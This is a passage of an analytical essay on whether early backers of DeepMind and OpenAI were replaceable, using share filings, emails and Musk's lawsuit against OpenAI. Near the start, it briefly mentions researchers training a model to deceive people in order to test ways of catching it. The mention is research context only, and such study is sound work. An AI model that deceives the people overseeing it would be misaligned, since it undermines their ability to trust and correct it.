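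The claim about learning from real systems is well supported. According to 80,000 Hours, people who worked on AI safety used to spend most of their time theorising or trying to get others to care. Now they can train a model to deceive people and test ways of catching it.

The rest depends on how much the dangerous systems come forward too. Suppose early funding makes weak but useful systems arrive *a* years sooner and dangerous ones *b* years sooner. Researchers lose *a* years in which they would have had only theory, and they gain *a* − *b* years with weak systems. If a year with real systems is worth *v* years of theory, the change in total preparation, measured in years of theory, is

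$$\Delta = v(a-b) - a$$

If weak systems come four years sooner and dangerous ones two years sooner, the early start helps only if a year with real systems is worth more than two years of theory, which seems quite likely. If the dangerous systems come three years sooner, a year with real systems has to be worth more than four years of theory. If they come four years sooner, there is no extra time with weak systems, and the early start can only do harm.

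The best objection is that an early start brings the dangerous systems forward by more than its supporters assume, because chips improve faster when companies invest more in them, and companies invest when they expect sales. Microsoft built more data centres as OpenAI grew, Nvidia raised production to meet demand from AI companies, and Altman tried to persuade the United Arab Emirates to put huge sums into chip manufacturing. The labs used spare computing power, but they also gave other companies a reason to make much more of it.

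Another problem for this view is when the most useful work would happen. Karnofsky thinks that even a few months with AI systems of roughly human ability could produce "millions of person-years" of work on safety and related problems, because the systems would do the work themselves. If so, those months matter more than several extra years with weak systems. Funders should then want the labs to be able to slow down at that stage, which is harder when several well-funded labs are competing.

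### The main disagreements

The two sides disagree most about how much the labs sped up the field, but they are often talking about different periods. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That could be true even if Karnofsky is also right in predicting a "slight slowing down" if careful people left the industry now.

People also disagree about whether careful people influenced the industry. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to release models above certain levels of capability without strong enough safeguards. The British government then asked the leading AI companies to set out similar policies, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. So Anthropic got its rivals to copy it, or at least helped to. Critics say the policies were too weak to matter, because a company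 can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes. They also accuse Anthropic of using its influence against stronger rules. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Anthropic opposed a provision that would have let the state sue companies before they had caused any harm. After lawmakers amended the bill, Anthropic gave it some support, but the governor vetoed it.

Even if Anthropic influenced its rivals, its funders may have had little influence over Anthropic. Tallinn took no board seat, and FTX's shares carried no votes. These backers mostly relied on the founders to stay careful once they had the money.

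It is also unclear how long a lab can stay careful when it has competitors. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023, less than a year after training Claude, Anthropic had begun to release it, explaining that it was no longer so far ahead of what the public already had. A month later the press obtained a pitch in which Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best AI of the day, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics still think it has been less reckless than OpenAI, so competition has not made the two companies identical.

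By October 2022, OpenAI's safety motives were hard to separate from its commercial ones. In an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit, and that the programmer Willison quoted on his blog, Altman told the board that he wanted to beat rivals to releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A company might want fewer labs and fewer powerful models in circulation because it worried about safety or because it wanted fewer competitors.

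## Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind: was there other money in 2010?

If any of the early backers was hard to replace, it should be Peter Thiel, who came first.

### One minute with Thiel

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to become far more intelligent than humans. He argued that researchers could build AGI by borrowing the brain's general methods without copying its wiring. But he was mostly there to meet Thiel. The journalist Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, because Thiel funded the conference and Hassabis wanted one minute with him.

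Legg already knew people in this world, having written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. At the summit, he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced both men to Thiel, according to a second *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, on the blog Millicosm.

Hassabis got a minute with Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. He had found out that Thiel played chess as a junior, according to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a reader's summary of the biography. So he talked about the bishop and the knight instead of his company. The two pieces are worth about the same, but the bishop controls long diagonals while the knight can reach squares the bishop can't. Hassabis said the tension between them made the game so rich. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) recounts that Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next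 day, and Hassabis remembers him deciding to invest at their first meeting.

Thiel wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis says Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought nobody could build a big technology company anywhere else, but the founders talked him round. His £1.4 million arrived that December.

Thiel had his own reason to like the idea. At the previous year's summit, he had said his biggest fear for the future was that the Singularity, when machines start improving themselves very fast, would take too long to come. Tallinn worried about nearly the opposite. Thiel thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, so if his money did speed up AGI, he got what he wanted.

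Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, so he would probably have found a way to reach him even without the two introductions and the remark about chess that led to the investment. It is harder to say what he would have done if Thiel had said no.

### How much other money there was

Hassabis has said that finding the first money was "very hard". Tremendous writes that he pitched to countless investors and almost all refused, but it names none of them. According to Blockworks, one prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his plan was "just nonsense". Blockworks also quotes Mallaby's conclusion that "there was no other capital available".

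That can't be quite right, because David Gammon and a few others did invest. The company's filings let us estimate how much. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011) lists three Founders Fund vehicles, which together held 2,471,998 series A shares, the class that DeepMind sold in its first round. The *Unaudited Accounts* (2011) give the total of series A shares as 2,996,998. So Thiel's firm bought 82% of the round, at about 57p a share. If the others paid the same price, they put in about £300,000 between them.

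They included Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist at MIT, and a company called Spring Surprise Limited. Each held 175,000 shares, worth about £100,000 at Thiel's price. That leaves 175,000 shares for everyone else, so Gammon probably didn't put more than about £100,000 into the round. He also served a term on DeepMind's board, according to Cambridge Angels' *David Gammon*. Hodson gives a higher total for the round, £2 million, which would mean that the other investors supplied £600,000.

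These figures also cast doubt on the story that Thiel bought half of DeepMind. In September 2011 the series A shares made up 47% of the company, and Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, held 39%. Founders Fund may have had a larger share at first, if DeepMind issued additional ordinary shares during the year. But "nearly half" describes the first investors' combined stake better than it describes Founders Fund's.

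Without Thiel, DeepMind might have had between £300,000 and £600,000. It lost £2.3 million in its first 27 months, or about £85,000 a month. At that rate the money would have lasted between three and a half and seven months. The company surely spent less at the start, and a few unpaid founders could have made the money last longer, but they could not have hired many researchers.

If Thiel had declined, Hassabis could also have kept looking for investors. No other offer close to £1.4 million is known, though he had less reason to seek one after Thiel agreed. Most of the rejected start-ups that Kerr and colleagues studied did not find venture funding elsewhere. Hassabis was more persuasive than most founders, but he was asking people to fund research with no product in sight. His chances of raising the money elsewhere were probably no better than even.

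### Tallinn and the later investors

Tallinn did not take part in DeepMind's first funding round. His fund invested in the second and third rounds (series B and C) and ended up with about 1% of the company. People often name him alongside Thiel as if both had funded DeepMind from the start, and Tallinn has called one such account "moderately misleading".

Filings help to date these rounds. Companies House's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, the British register's list of the company's documents, records new shares on 31 January, 1 February and 12 March 2012. This was almost certainly the second round. By 2 December 2013 there was another large batch, which fits the third. DeepMind's *Unaudited Accounts* (2013) give the total that shareholders had paid for their shares at the end of 2012 and 2013, so the average price of the new shares is easy to work out:

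| By | Shares in existence | New money | Average price of a new share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 6.4 million | about £1.7 million | about 57p (series A only) |
| March 2012 | 10.6 million | about £15 million | about £3.50 |
| December 2013 | 15.5 million | £24.7 million | about £5 |

The investors of early 2012 paid about six times as much per share as Thiel had a little over a year earlier. They may have paid more than the table suggests, because Hassabis must have received some of the new shares, probably at a low price. By the time of the sale, he alone held more shares than the total number of ordinary shares in September 2011.

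This price rise suggests that DeepMind now had a choice of investors. In the autumn of 2012 AlexNet, a program from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, beat all its rivals at recognising objects in photographs, and large technology companies began competing for people who could build such systems. DeepMind had already raised its £15 million, so this new interest in AI can't explain the higher price. More likely, the price rose because DeepMind now had staff, a year of work behind it and a well-known investor. Three founders with only a business plan might have found it nearly as hard to raise money in early 2012 as in 2010.

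Tallinn's money was therefore much easier to replace than Thiel's. One per cent of the company was about 164,000 shares, which would have cost less than £1 million at the average prices of the two rounds. DeepMind raised about £40 million in those rounds. Tallinn's board seat gave him more influence than his shares did, but he wasn't one of the people who got the company started.

Musk also invested around 2012. Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, followed in 2013, a year after its founder Solina Chau met Hassabis. Lists of DeepMind's investors also include the American entrepreneur Scott Banister, usually without a date.

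### The round that nearly failed

DeepMind hoped to raise $65 million in its third round, with Founders Fund as the lead investor. A lead investor agrees the price and terms, and others usually follow. Then Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, called to say his colleagues no longer wanted to lead.

Suleyman turned to Chau. DeepMind had offered her $2.5 million of the round, less than she wanted, and tianpan.co reports that she now put in $13.6 million. The extra $11.1 million more than replaced the $10 million that Founders Fund, the lead investor, had reportedly promised. But her money did not give other investors the confidence that Founders Fund's would have, and the round closed at just over $25 million, less than half the target.

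The two retellings of Mallaby's book differ on what Founders Fund did. According to Blockworks, the fund went back on its $10 million promise, while according to tianpan.co, it gave up its role as lead investor but still invested $9.2 million. The fund did buy more shares after 2011, because its holding had grown from 2.5 million to 4.5 million shares by the time of the sale.

A bigger problem with the claim that DeepMind nearly missed payroll is that the company began 2013 with £13.7 million in the bank and lost £6.6 million during the year. Even if it had sold no shares that year, it would have ended with about £7 million, enough for roughly another year at the same rate. Hassabis told Mallaby that the experience was "deeply scary", and he may have been thinking of the larger payroll he was planning, but the company does not seem to have been weeks from closing.

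The accounts also record £24.7 million (about $40 million) of new money for 2013. Perhaps someone later repeated the figure in pounds as if it were in dollars. If so, the round came closer to its target than the story suggests, and DeepMind was better able to replace a backer in 2013 than Hassabis remembers.

### What 27% of DeepMind could control

When Google bought the company, its shareholders included these:

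| Shareholder | Shares | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 21% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4% |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3% |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | about 164,000, by his estimate of 1% | 1% |
| Everyone else | about 6.2 million | 38% |

The share counts, except Tallinn's, come from Pulse. Founders Fund held more than any one founder, but the three founders together held 31%.

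Under British company law, changing a company's constitution takes three-quarters of the votes, while appointing or removing a director takes more than half. If its shares carried ordinary votes, Founders Fund could use its 27% stake to block a change to DeepMind's constitution, but it needed other shareholders' support to pass any resolution. Investors often negotiate further rights, such as a veto over a sale, but we can't tell from the size of its stake whether Thiel's firm had any. It did not control the board. DeepMind told Pulse that Nosek represented the fund there and that "the founders always held a board majority".

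The more useful power was to refuse the next investment. Founders Fund used it in 2013, and could do so without winning a vote.

### Google, Facebook and Musk

Before long some of the richest companies in the world wanted to buy DeepMind. Google may have tried and failed as early as 2012, according to a *Forbes* report repeated by the trade site MrWeb, though that is thin evidence. Google's successful approach began with an email from Alan Eustace, an executive whom Larry Page had asked to assemble AI teams. Page may have heard about DeepMind from Musk, who had boasted to him about investing in it, according to the LessWrong *Book review*.

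In autumn 2013 Page and Hassabis talked at Musk's birthday party. Page said that Hassabis could spend his career building a company like Google, or he could use Google to build AGI. Hassabis, who was tired of explaining himself to investors, thought this "a pretty good argument".

Facebook was bidding too. Its offer combined a lower price per share with large bonuses for the founders, so it was worth more to them but not necessarily to their investors. Hassabis went to dinner at Mark Zuckerberg's house and steered the conversation from AI to virtual reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg seemed equally excited by all of them. Hassabis wanted a buyer who thought AI mattered more than the other technologies, and chose Google.

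Musk tried to stop the sale to Google. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, and he worked with Nosek to find the money for a rival bid. Mallaby's readers disagree about the result. The LessWrong review says DeepMind rejected Musk's bid, while tianpan.co says no formal offer ever reached the board. Musk would have struggled to match Google, because Hassabis wanted a lot of computing power and it was doubtful that Musk could raise enough to pay for it without Thiel's support. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised such sums as independent companies, but nobody had done it in 2013.

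Nosek was in an odd position, because his own firm had declined to lead the last round and he was now helping Musk look for a way to stop Google from buying DeepMind. His firm also had good reason to take Google's money. Venture funds usually have to return cash to their own investors within about ten years, but research has no end date. At a sale price of $600 million, the firm's shares were worth about $164 million. Cambridge Angels gives the price as £400 million, which would make each share that had cost Thiel 57p worth about £24.

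Hodson writes that Hassabis didn't need to sell DeepMind because he had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games, though others have presented the sale as a rescue. DeepMind's financial accounts support Hodson on the cash, showing £32.0 million at the end of 2013, enough to cover nearly five years of losses at that year's rate. The games plan is less convincing, since Hassabis's previous games company had failed.

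Google could spend on a much larger scale than independent investors could. In 2015 DeepMind lost £54.3 million, far more than it had in the bank before the sale. Independent investors could have funded DeepMind at its 2013 size for years, but probably not the much larger lab it became.

### The safety terms

Besides money, the founders asked Google for an independent board to review the ethics and safety of how it used DeepMind's technology, a ban on military uses, and the freedom to run their own research from London. Google agreed to all three conditions, and the companies announced the deal in January 2014.

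Hodson reported five years later that senior barristers had drawn up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to an anonymous source familiar with the deal, it put any AGI that DeepMind built under the control of an Ethics Board. A different source told him that all three founders sat on the board. On paper this was a strong protection, because Google could not take the technology whenever it wanted.

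The ethics board met once, according to tianpan.co, and neither company published its membership. Google's general AI principles later replaced the board. One weakness of the contract was that it put the board in charge of AGI, which did not yet exist. The board had little to do until someone decided that AGI had arrived, and in the meantime Google could absorb DeepMind and sell products based on its research.

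An attempt at outside oversight also went badly. Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman to a safety meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then helped start OpenAI, which left Hassabis feeling double-crossed.

The military ban did not last either. By 2024 DeepMind researchers were circulating a letter in which they protested against the company's military contracts and cited the terms of the sale. Hassabis has since lost faith in formal oversight, and said that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be right, but he also had an interest in thinking so, because he had accepted Google's resources on the basis of promises that Google did not keep.

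The terms came from the founders. Suleyman was the keenest on an ethics board, and Thiel and Tallinn play no part in accounts of the negotiation. The investors may have helped indirectly, since the cash from the last round left Hassabis free to walk away.

### Existence, timing and character

Thiel was probably decisive to DeepMind's existence. He supplied most of the first round, and the other investors put in too little to fund a research company for long. Evidence that another investor was ready to offer £1 million in 2010 would change this judgement. Tallinn, Musk and Horizons were not decisive in this sense, because they joined a company that already existed and, at least from 2012, could raise money at much better prices.

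If DeepMind had survived without Thiel, it would probably have started serious work one or two years later. Hassabis might have raised enough from angel investors during 2011, or waited until AlexNet changed investors' minds at the end of 2012. If he had waited, he would also have had to compete with Google and Facebook for researchers. For the later rounds, the evidence suggests a delay of months at most.

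DeepMind's backers mattered less than its founders, who chose the research, kept the company in London and wrote the safety terms. The main exception is Founders Fund's refusal to lead the third round, which made Hassabis more willing to listen to Google. If the fund had led a full $65 million round, DeepMind might have stayed independent longer, though with much less computing power. Tallinn had hoped to keep out less careful investors, but he held 1% of the shares, so he can't have displaced many.

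## Musk's pledge to OpenAI, and what happened when he stopped paying

OpenAI's early years are a better test than DeepMind's of whether an early funder could be replaced. Musk, its largest donor, stopped his regular gifts less than two years after the launch, when the lab had no investors and nothing to sell. His lawsuit later revealed emails, private notes and sworn testimony about how the founders managed without those gifts.

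### The billion-dollar pledge

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's chief executive and president, had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI published, Musk called for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested announcing $1 billion. In the version in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote "This is real" and then promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't.

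In another email that December, Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was "to attract top talent". For that, the funding didn't have to arrive at once, or even at all, as long as researchers who were thinking of leaving Google believed that the new lab wouldn't run out of money.

The launch post did not say how much of the $1 billion each of its nine donors had promised. No breakdown was needed because Musk had offered to fill any gap, so the total would hold even if the other eight gave nothing. In its counterclaims against him, OpenAI (2025) treated the whole sum as Musk's pledge. He conceded much of this on the witness stand, and a courtroom post took its title from his testimony, *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars*. The words "up to" give him a partial defense, since a donor who promises up to a certain sum hasn't broken his word if the lab needs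 less. But his 2015 email had no such limit, and by 2018 OpenAI was asking for more than it could raise.

In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) put the donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, or 13% of the sum it had announced. The non-profit received only $3,066 in 2021, according to TechStory, so the total through that year is essentially unchanged.

### What Musk paid

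Musk lowered his estimate of how much he gave OpenAI from $100 million to about $50 million, and then to $38 million under oath. TechCrunch reviewed the public filings in 2023 and could trace only about $15 million to him, The Tribune reported.

Much of the rest was probably hard to trace because Musk gave it through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman ran. A donor-advised fund takes ownership of a donor's money and later passes it to a charity the donor recommends, so the gift can appear under the fund's name.

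OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk therefore "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and had no right to sue over them. Even if they were right in law, this doesn't change how much influence he had. The funds presumably sent the money because he recommended it, so OpenAI would not have received it without him.

Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year in rent for OpenAI's main office, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. He stopped paying the rent in 2020, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. PBS dates the whole $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017, which can't be right if the total includes rent he paid until 2020. More likely, he made six quarterly gifts in that period, totaling $30 million, and the rest was a little under three years'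 rent.

So Musk stopped only some of his payments. He testified that he gave more than $10 million after his co-founders assured him that OpenAI would remain a non-profit. He probably meant their assurances during the September 2017 dispute, and if so, the lab still received substantial support from him afterwards. But the quarterly gifts had been worth $20 million a year, and the rent was worth only $3 million.

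### Why his share can be 29% or 70%

Musk's $38 million was 29% of the $133.2 million that OpenAI's non-profit received. OpenAI puts his giving at no more than $45 million, which would be 34%. But in November 2017 Brockman recorded Musk's complaint that he "didn't expect to be 70% of the cash contributions". Musk's lawyers later claimed in their filing on damages that he gave "roughly 60 percent" of the seed funding, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI*.

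All three figures could be right, because they cover different periods:

| Musk's share | Where it comes from | Period | Total donations it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Musk, in Brockman's notes | up to November 2017 | $43–54 million |
| about 60% | Musk's filing on damages | the "seed" years | about $63 million |
| 29% | Musk's testimony and OpenAI's tax filings | 2016–2021 | $133.2 million |

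The range in the first row depends on whether Musk had given $30 million or the full $38 million by then. Either way, other donors had given only $13–16 million in nearly two years. At least $79 million more arrived after November 2017, almost all of it from other people, so Musk's share fell and each side in the lawsuit had a reason to prefer the period it used.

Musk's early share is the better guide to whether OpenAI needed him at the start. It may understate how much the lab relied on him in 2016, because Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant didn't begin until 2017. If a third of that grant had arrived by November, all the remaining donors had given only $3–6 million. Altman's early $3.75 million would account for much of that if it counts as a gift, though TechStory describes it as a loan that he later forgave. Musk's claim to have provided "all of the initial funding" would then be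 only a slight exaggeration for OpenAI's first year.

This calculation depends on the 70% figure, which Musk mentioned while complaining about the other donors. Brockman recorded it without saying whether he had checked it.

### How the money stopped

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders thought donations would not be enough. Sutskever wanted to expand the lab's stock of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000. In a July email that OpenAI (2024) published, he estimated that the expansion would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million in running costs for a year. That alone would have used up most of a year's gifts from Musk. Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion.

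In August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the lab's next step, and the founders spent the following weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever emailed him that these terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Nine minutes later, by the emails' timestamps, Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay".

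Musk gave the jury a different account of the dispute. He said that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as other investors joined, and that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI*.

Musk may have stopped paying before that email. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's wealth, wrote that a payment was "ready to go out" when he learned of the pause, according to AIChief's *We are now hearing about the pause in quarterly donations*. If Musk made his last quarterly gift in May, as PBS's dates suggest, the next was due in August, while the founders were still negotiating.

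OpenAI might have got the money back by accepting Musk's terms. In October his go-between, Shivon Zilis, told Brockman and Sutskever that he wanted two more board seats, a promise that they wouldn't quit for some time, and an agreement on poaching staff. They never agreed, which suggests they had some hope of finding other money. It could also mean that they feared Musk's control more than a shortage of cash. In November Brockman ranked their options, and the last was to quit and do "our own thing", so even the end of OpenAI might not have broken up the team.

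### Who filled the gap

Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" and had "an extremely short runway of cash", according to the courtroom post *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. The quoted testimony doesn't specify how many months of cash were left. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs for a time.

OpenAI then tried to raise $100 million for 2018 and got just under $50 million. The same post names the major donors as Hoffman's Aphorism Foundation, Fidelity Charitable, Gabe Newell, Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation, Amazon Web Services and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018.

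Newell runs Valve, the company that makes Dota 2, and the launch post had not named him as a donor. He gave $20,008,279 in 2018, according to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*, which took the figure from a court document. Musk's quarterly gifts had added up to almost exactly that much in a year. At one point Newell was also the only member of OpenAI's informal advisory board.

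Even in this unusually well-documented case, we can't work out *r*, the share of a backer's money that others would have supplied, because we don't know why Newell gave. His money replaced Musk's, making *r* 1, only if he gave because Musk had stopped. If he gave because he liked seeing a program learn his company's game, he might have given the same amount anyway. OpenAI would then have had nearly $70 million in 2018 with Musk's gifts, instead of just under $50 million without them. OpenAI survived, but losing the gifts cost it up to $20 million that year.

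The other donations don't settle the question either. Good Ventures was paying for Open Philanthropy's grant, which began before the dispute. Hoffman and Amazon were among the nine original donors, so they may have been paying what they had promised in 2015. Fidelity Charitable runs donor-advised funds for many people, and Musk had used one, so some of its 2018 money could have been his. The amount Alameda gave is not public.

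OpenAI fell short of its $100 million target by half, which is better evidence that Musk was hard to replace. If many other people had been willing to give large sums to an AGI lab, it should have come closer. Musk had warned Brockman about this in November, saying that Bill Gates "didn't even stop by" the office despite Musk's efforts and that Moskovitz gave money but never came. Musk was trying to show how badly OpenAI needed him, but the fundraising partly proved him right.

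### Did OpenAI slow down?

Brockman didn't think at the time that money was holding OpenAI back. In his notes of 6 November 2017, he estimated that the lab would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." OpenAI published these notes in response to Musk's quotations from them.

This is consistent with Altman's testimony about the short runway, because a lab can be three months from running out of money and still have no good use for an extra million this week. Sutskever had written in July that OpenAI's bottleneck was the "number of smart people trying out ideas", though he also wanted many more chips.

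But Brockman was not a neutral judge. He was working out whether OpenAI could manage without its largest donor, and a few lines later he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". By January 2018 he was telling Musk that OpenAI was losing people, "but pretty much only on comp" (pay), a problem that more money would surely have eased.

OpenAI's hiring plans suggest that the end of Musk's quarterly gifts had only a small effect. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 staff, and Sutskever wanted 120 by January 2019. Six months later, after the gifts had stopped, Brockman was aiming for 100 by the end of 2018, about a sixth fewer. But he also wanted 300 by the end of 2019, compared with the 200 Sutskever had planned. If a shortage of money caused the lower target for 2018, Brockman expected the shortage to be temporary.

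The lab also kept its main projects. In December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk about a final Dota tournament, new demonstrations of a robotic hand and fast progress on language. He added that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Just under $50 million in donations probably would not have lasted that long at close to the spending rate in Brockman's notes, so Altman may also have been counting on investors. Still, OpenAI's runway had gone from extremely short to comfortable in about 15 months.

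OpenAI kept its staff and its plans, so by that measure Musk's gifts were largely replaceable by then. The pause probably delayed OpenAI by a few months at most. But we can't tell from this evidence whether there were experiments that researchers never proposed because they knew the budget was tight.

### From donors to Microsoft

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's recent conversations had shown an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". In other words, other people would put up the money, but they wanted a return.

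OpenAI's founders first considered selling digital tokens to the public to raise $10 billion. Musk supported the idea in mid-January 2018, then decided within weeks that OpenAI would lose its credibility if it went ahead. OpenAI set up a for-profit company that September and announced it the following March. Investors could earn up to a fixed limit, and any profit beyond that went to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control.

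Even this was hard to sell to investors. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put in $50 million, twice his firm's largest previous first investment, at a valuation of $1 billion. He told Fortune (2026) that he sent his firm's investors an apology letter, the only one in 20 years, admitting "how foolhardy this looks". His $50 million was about as much as all of OpenAI's donations in 2018, and more than Musk had given in total.

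Microsoft followed in July 2019 with $1 billion, as part of a deal to supply OpenAI with computing power. It had been in touch with the lab since at least March 2018, when, a few weeks after Musk left the board, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Altman to ask whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans", according to Public Notice's *Musk aims to kneecap OpenAI with Altman trollsuit*. The question was reasonable, because the donors had funded a non-profit and would not share in OpenAI's profits.

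Microsoft's investment was more than seven times the total donors gave OpenAI from 2016 to 2020. It far more than replaced Musk's $20 million a year, and was closer to a replacement for the money he had promised but never paid.

About $867 million of the $1 billion pledge never arrived. At Brockman's upper limit of $150 million a year, that would have kept OpenAI going for nearly six years. If Musk had covered the shortfall, as he said he would, OpenAI could have put off taking money from investors, perhaps until after it had built GPT-3. Its costs were rising too fast for it to wait indefinitely. According to OpenAI, GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1, released in 2018. But a few more years as a charity might have made OpenAI a different organisation, so Musk's decision to withhold the money may have influenced its character more than his donations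 did.

His defenders could reply that he was never going to fund a lab he didn't trust, and that his co-founders wanted a for-profit company anyway. The emails support the second point. By July 2017, before any of his gifts was late, Musk and Brockman had agreed that the non-profit might no longer be the right structure. So the pause in his donations did not cause OpenAI to become more commercial, though it probably made the change more urgent.

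Musk's departure had a clearer effect on who would control OpenAI. He had proposed moving it into Tesla with an immediate budget of $1 billion, and his co-founders refused. If he had kept paying on his own terms, he would probably have controlled OpenAI. Microsoft's money came with commercial pressure, but at first it left the non-profit's board in charge.

In December 2018 Musk also forecast that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering compared with Google without a dramatic change, and he told its founders to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He was roughly right about how much money they would need, but wrong about whether anyone would give it to them.

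### Why 2018 can't settle 2015

OpenAI's survival shows that by 2018 it could carry on without its biggest donor, but gives much less evidence about whether Altman and Brockman could have started the lab without Musk in 2015.

By the time Musk stopped giving, OpenAI had about 55 staff, a program that could beat top Dota players, and an office whose rent he was still paying. Brockman wrote that "we have this great position of power", though he worried it could disappear quickly. Musk's money had paid for much of the work that Newell, Khosla and Microsoft could look at before deciding whether to fund OpenAI.

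Some evidence suggests that a lab would have opened anyway. In its counterclaims, OpenAI says that Altman brought the idea to Musk in May 2015, after discussing it with Brockman. Musk joined a dinner about it in July. By November, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had sent job offers to their founding team, and they planned to attach the lab to Y Combinator. Musk asked to be more involved only after meeting the recruits, on condition that Y Combinator did not run the lab. This is one party's version in a lawsuit, and Musk told the jury that the idea was his, though the job offers, at least, would be hard to invent.

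Money would have been the problem. Apart from Musk and Open Philanthropy, donors gave perhaps $3–6 million in the first two years. That would have supported a small research group, but not OpenAI's, which had 55 people and wanted 5,000 GPUs. Y Combinator might have helped, although its research arm was listed as a donor in 2015 and gave nothing.

Musk's promise may be part of the reason the others gave so little. He had said he would cover whatever they didn't provide, so they could safely wait. He seems to have resented this, and complained to Brockman about "all these names on the website" who had not contributed. Without his promise, some of them might have paid earlier, but others might never have lent their names, because they trusted the project partly because Musk's name was on it. The sums alone don't show which effect was larger.

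Without Musk, OpenAI would most likely have been a smaller lab supported by Y Combinator, and it would have had to look for investors sooner. He was therefore decisive for its size and form in the first two years, but Altman and Brockman would probably have started something without him. Altman called Musk a "critical contributor" even when testifying against him, when he had good reason to play down Musk's part. Sutskever and the others might not have joined a poorer, less famous lab without Musk to persuade them.

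### What the court decided

Musk first sued in a state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed in federal court in August. By the trial, he was seeking between $79 billion and $134 billion for gains by OpenAI and Microsoft. Engadget reports that he based the amount on a share of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. Even if he were legally entitled to all of it, the amount would not measure how differently AI would have developed without him.

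Much of the trial was about what Musk's gifts entitled him to. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said, "No restrictions were placed on Mr. Musk's donations", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. If so, his influence over OpenAI came from his board seat and the threat to stop giving, and that threat lost its force once OpenAI could find other money.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal update in Chinese. Following the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors stopped there and did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Because the jury was advisory, its verdict did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it two days later. OpenAI now says on its website that the court has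 "affirmed" the verdict, which most likely refers to her order and not to a ruling on appeal.

Musk's side announced that he would appeal. Because the rest of the case was still open, he asked the judge on 19 May for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. Mondaq reports that, as of 10 August, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. His remaining claims, mostly about competition between AI companies, and OpenAI's counterclaims were still going ahead, while a court-appointed mediator tried to settle the whole dispute.

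## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI: months of runway and a board seat

In March 2017, a few months before Musk stopped his quarterly gifts, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money, so the grant could go wrong if Karnofsky changed nothing at OpenAI or if the money helped the lab build powerful AI sooner.

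### The deal

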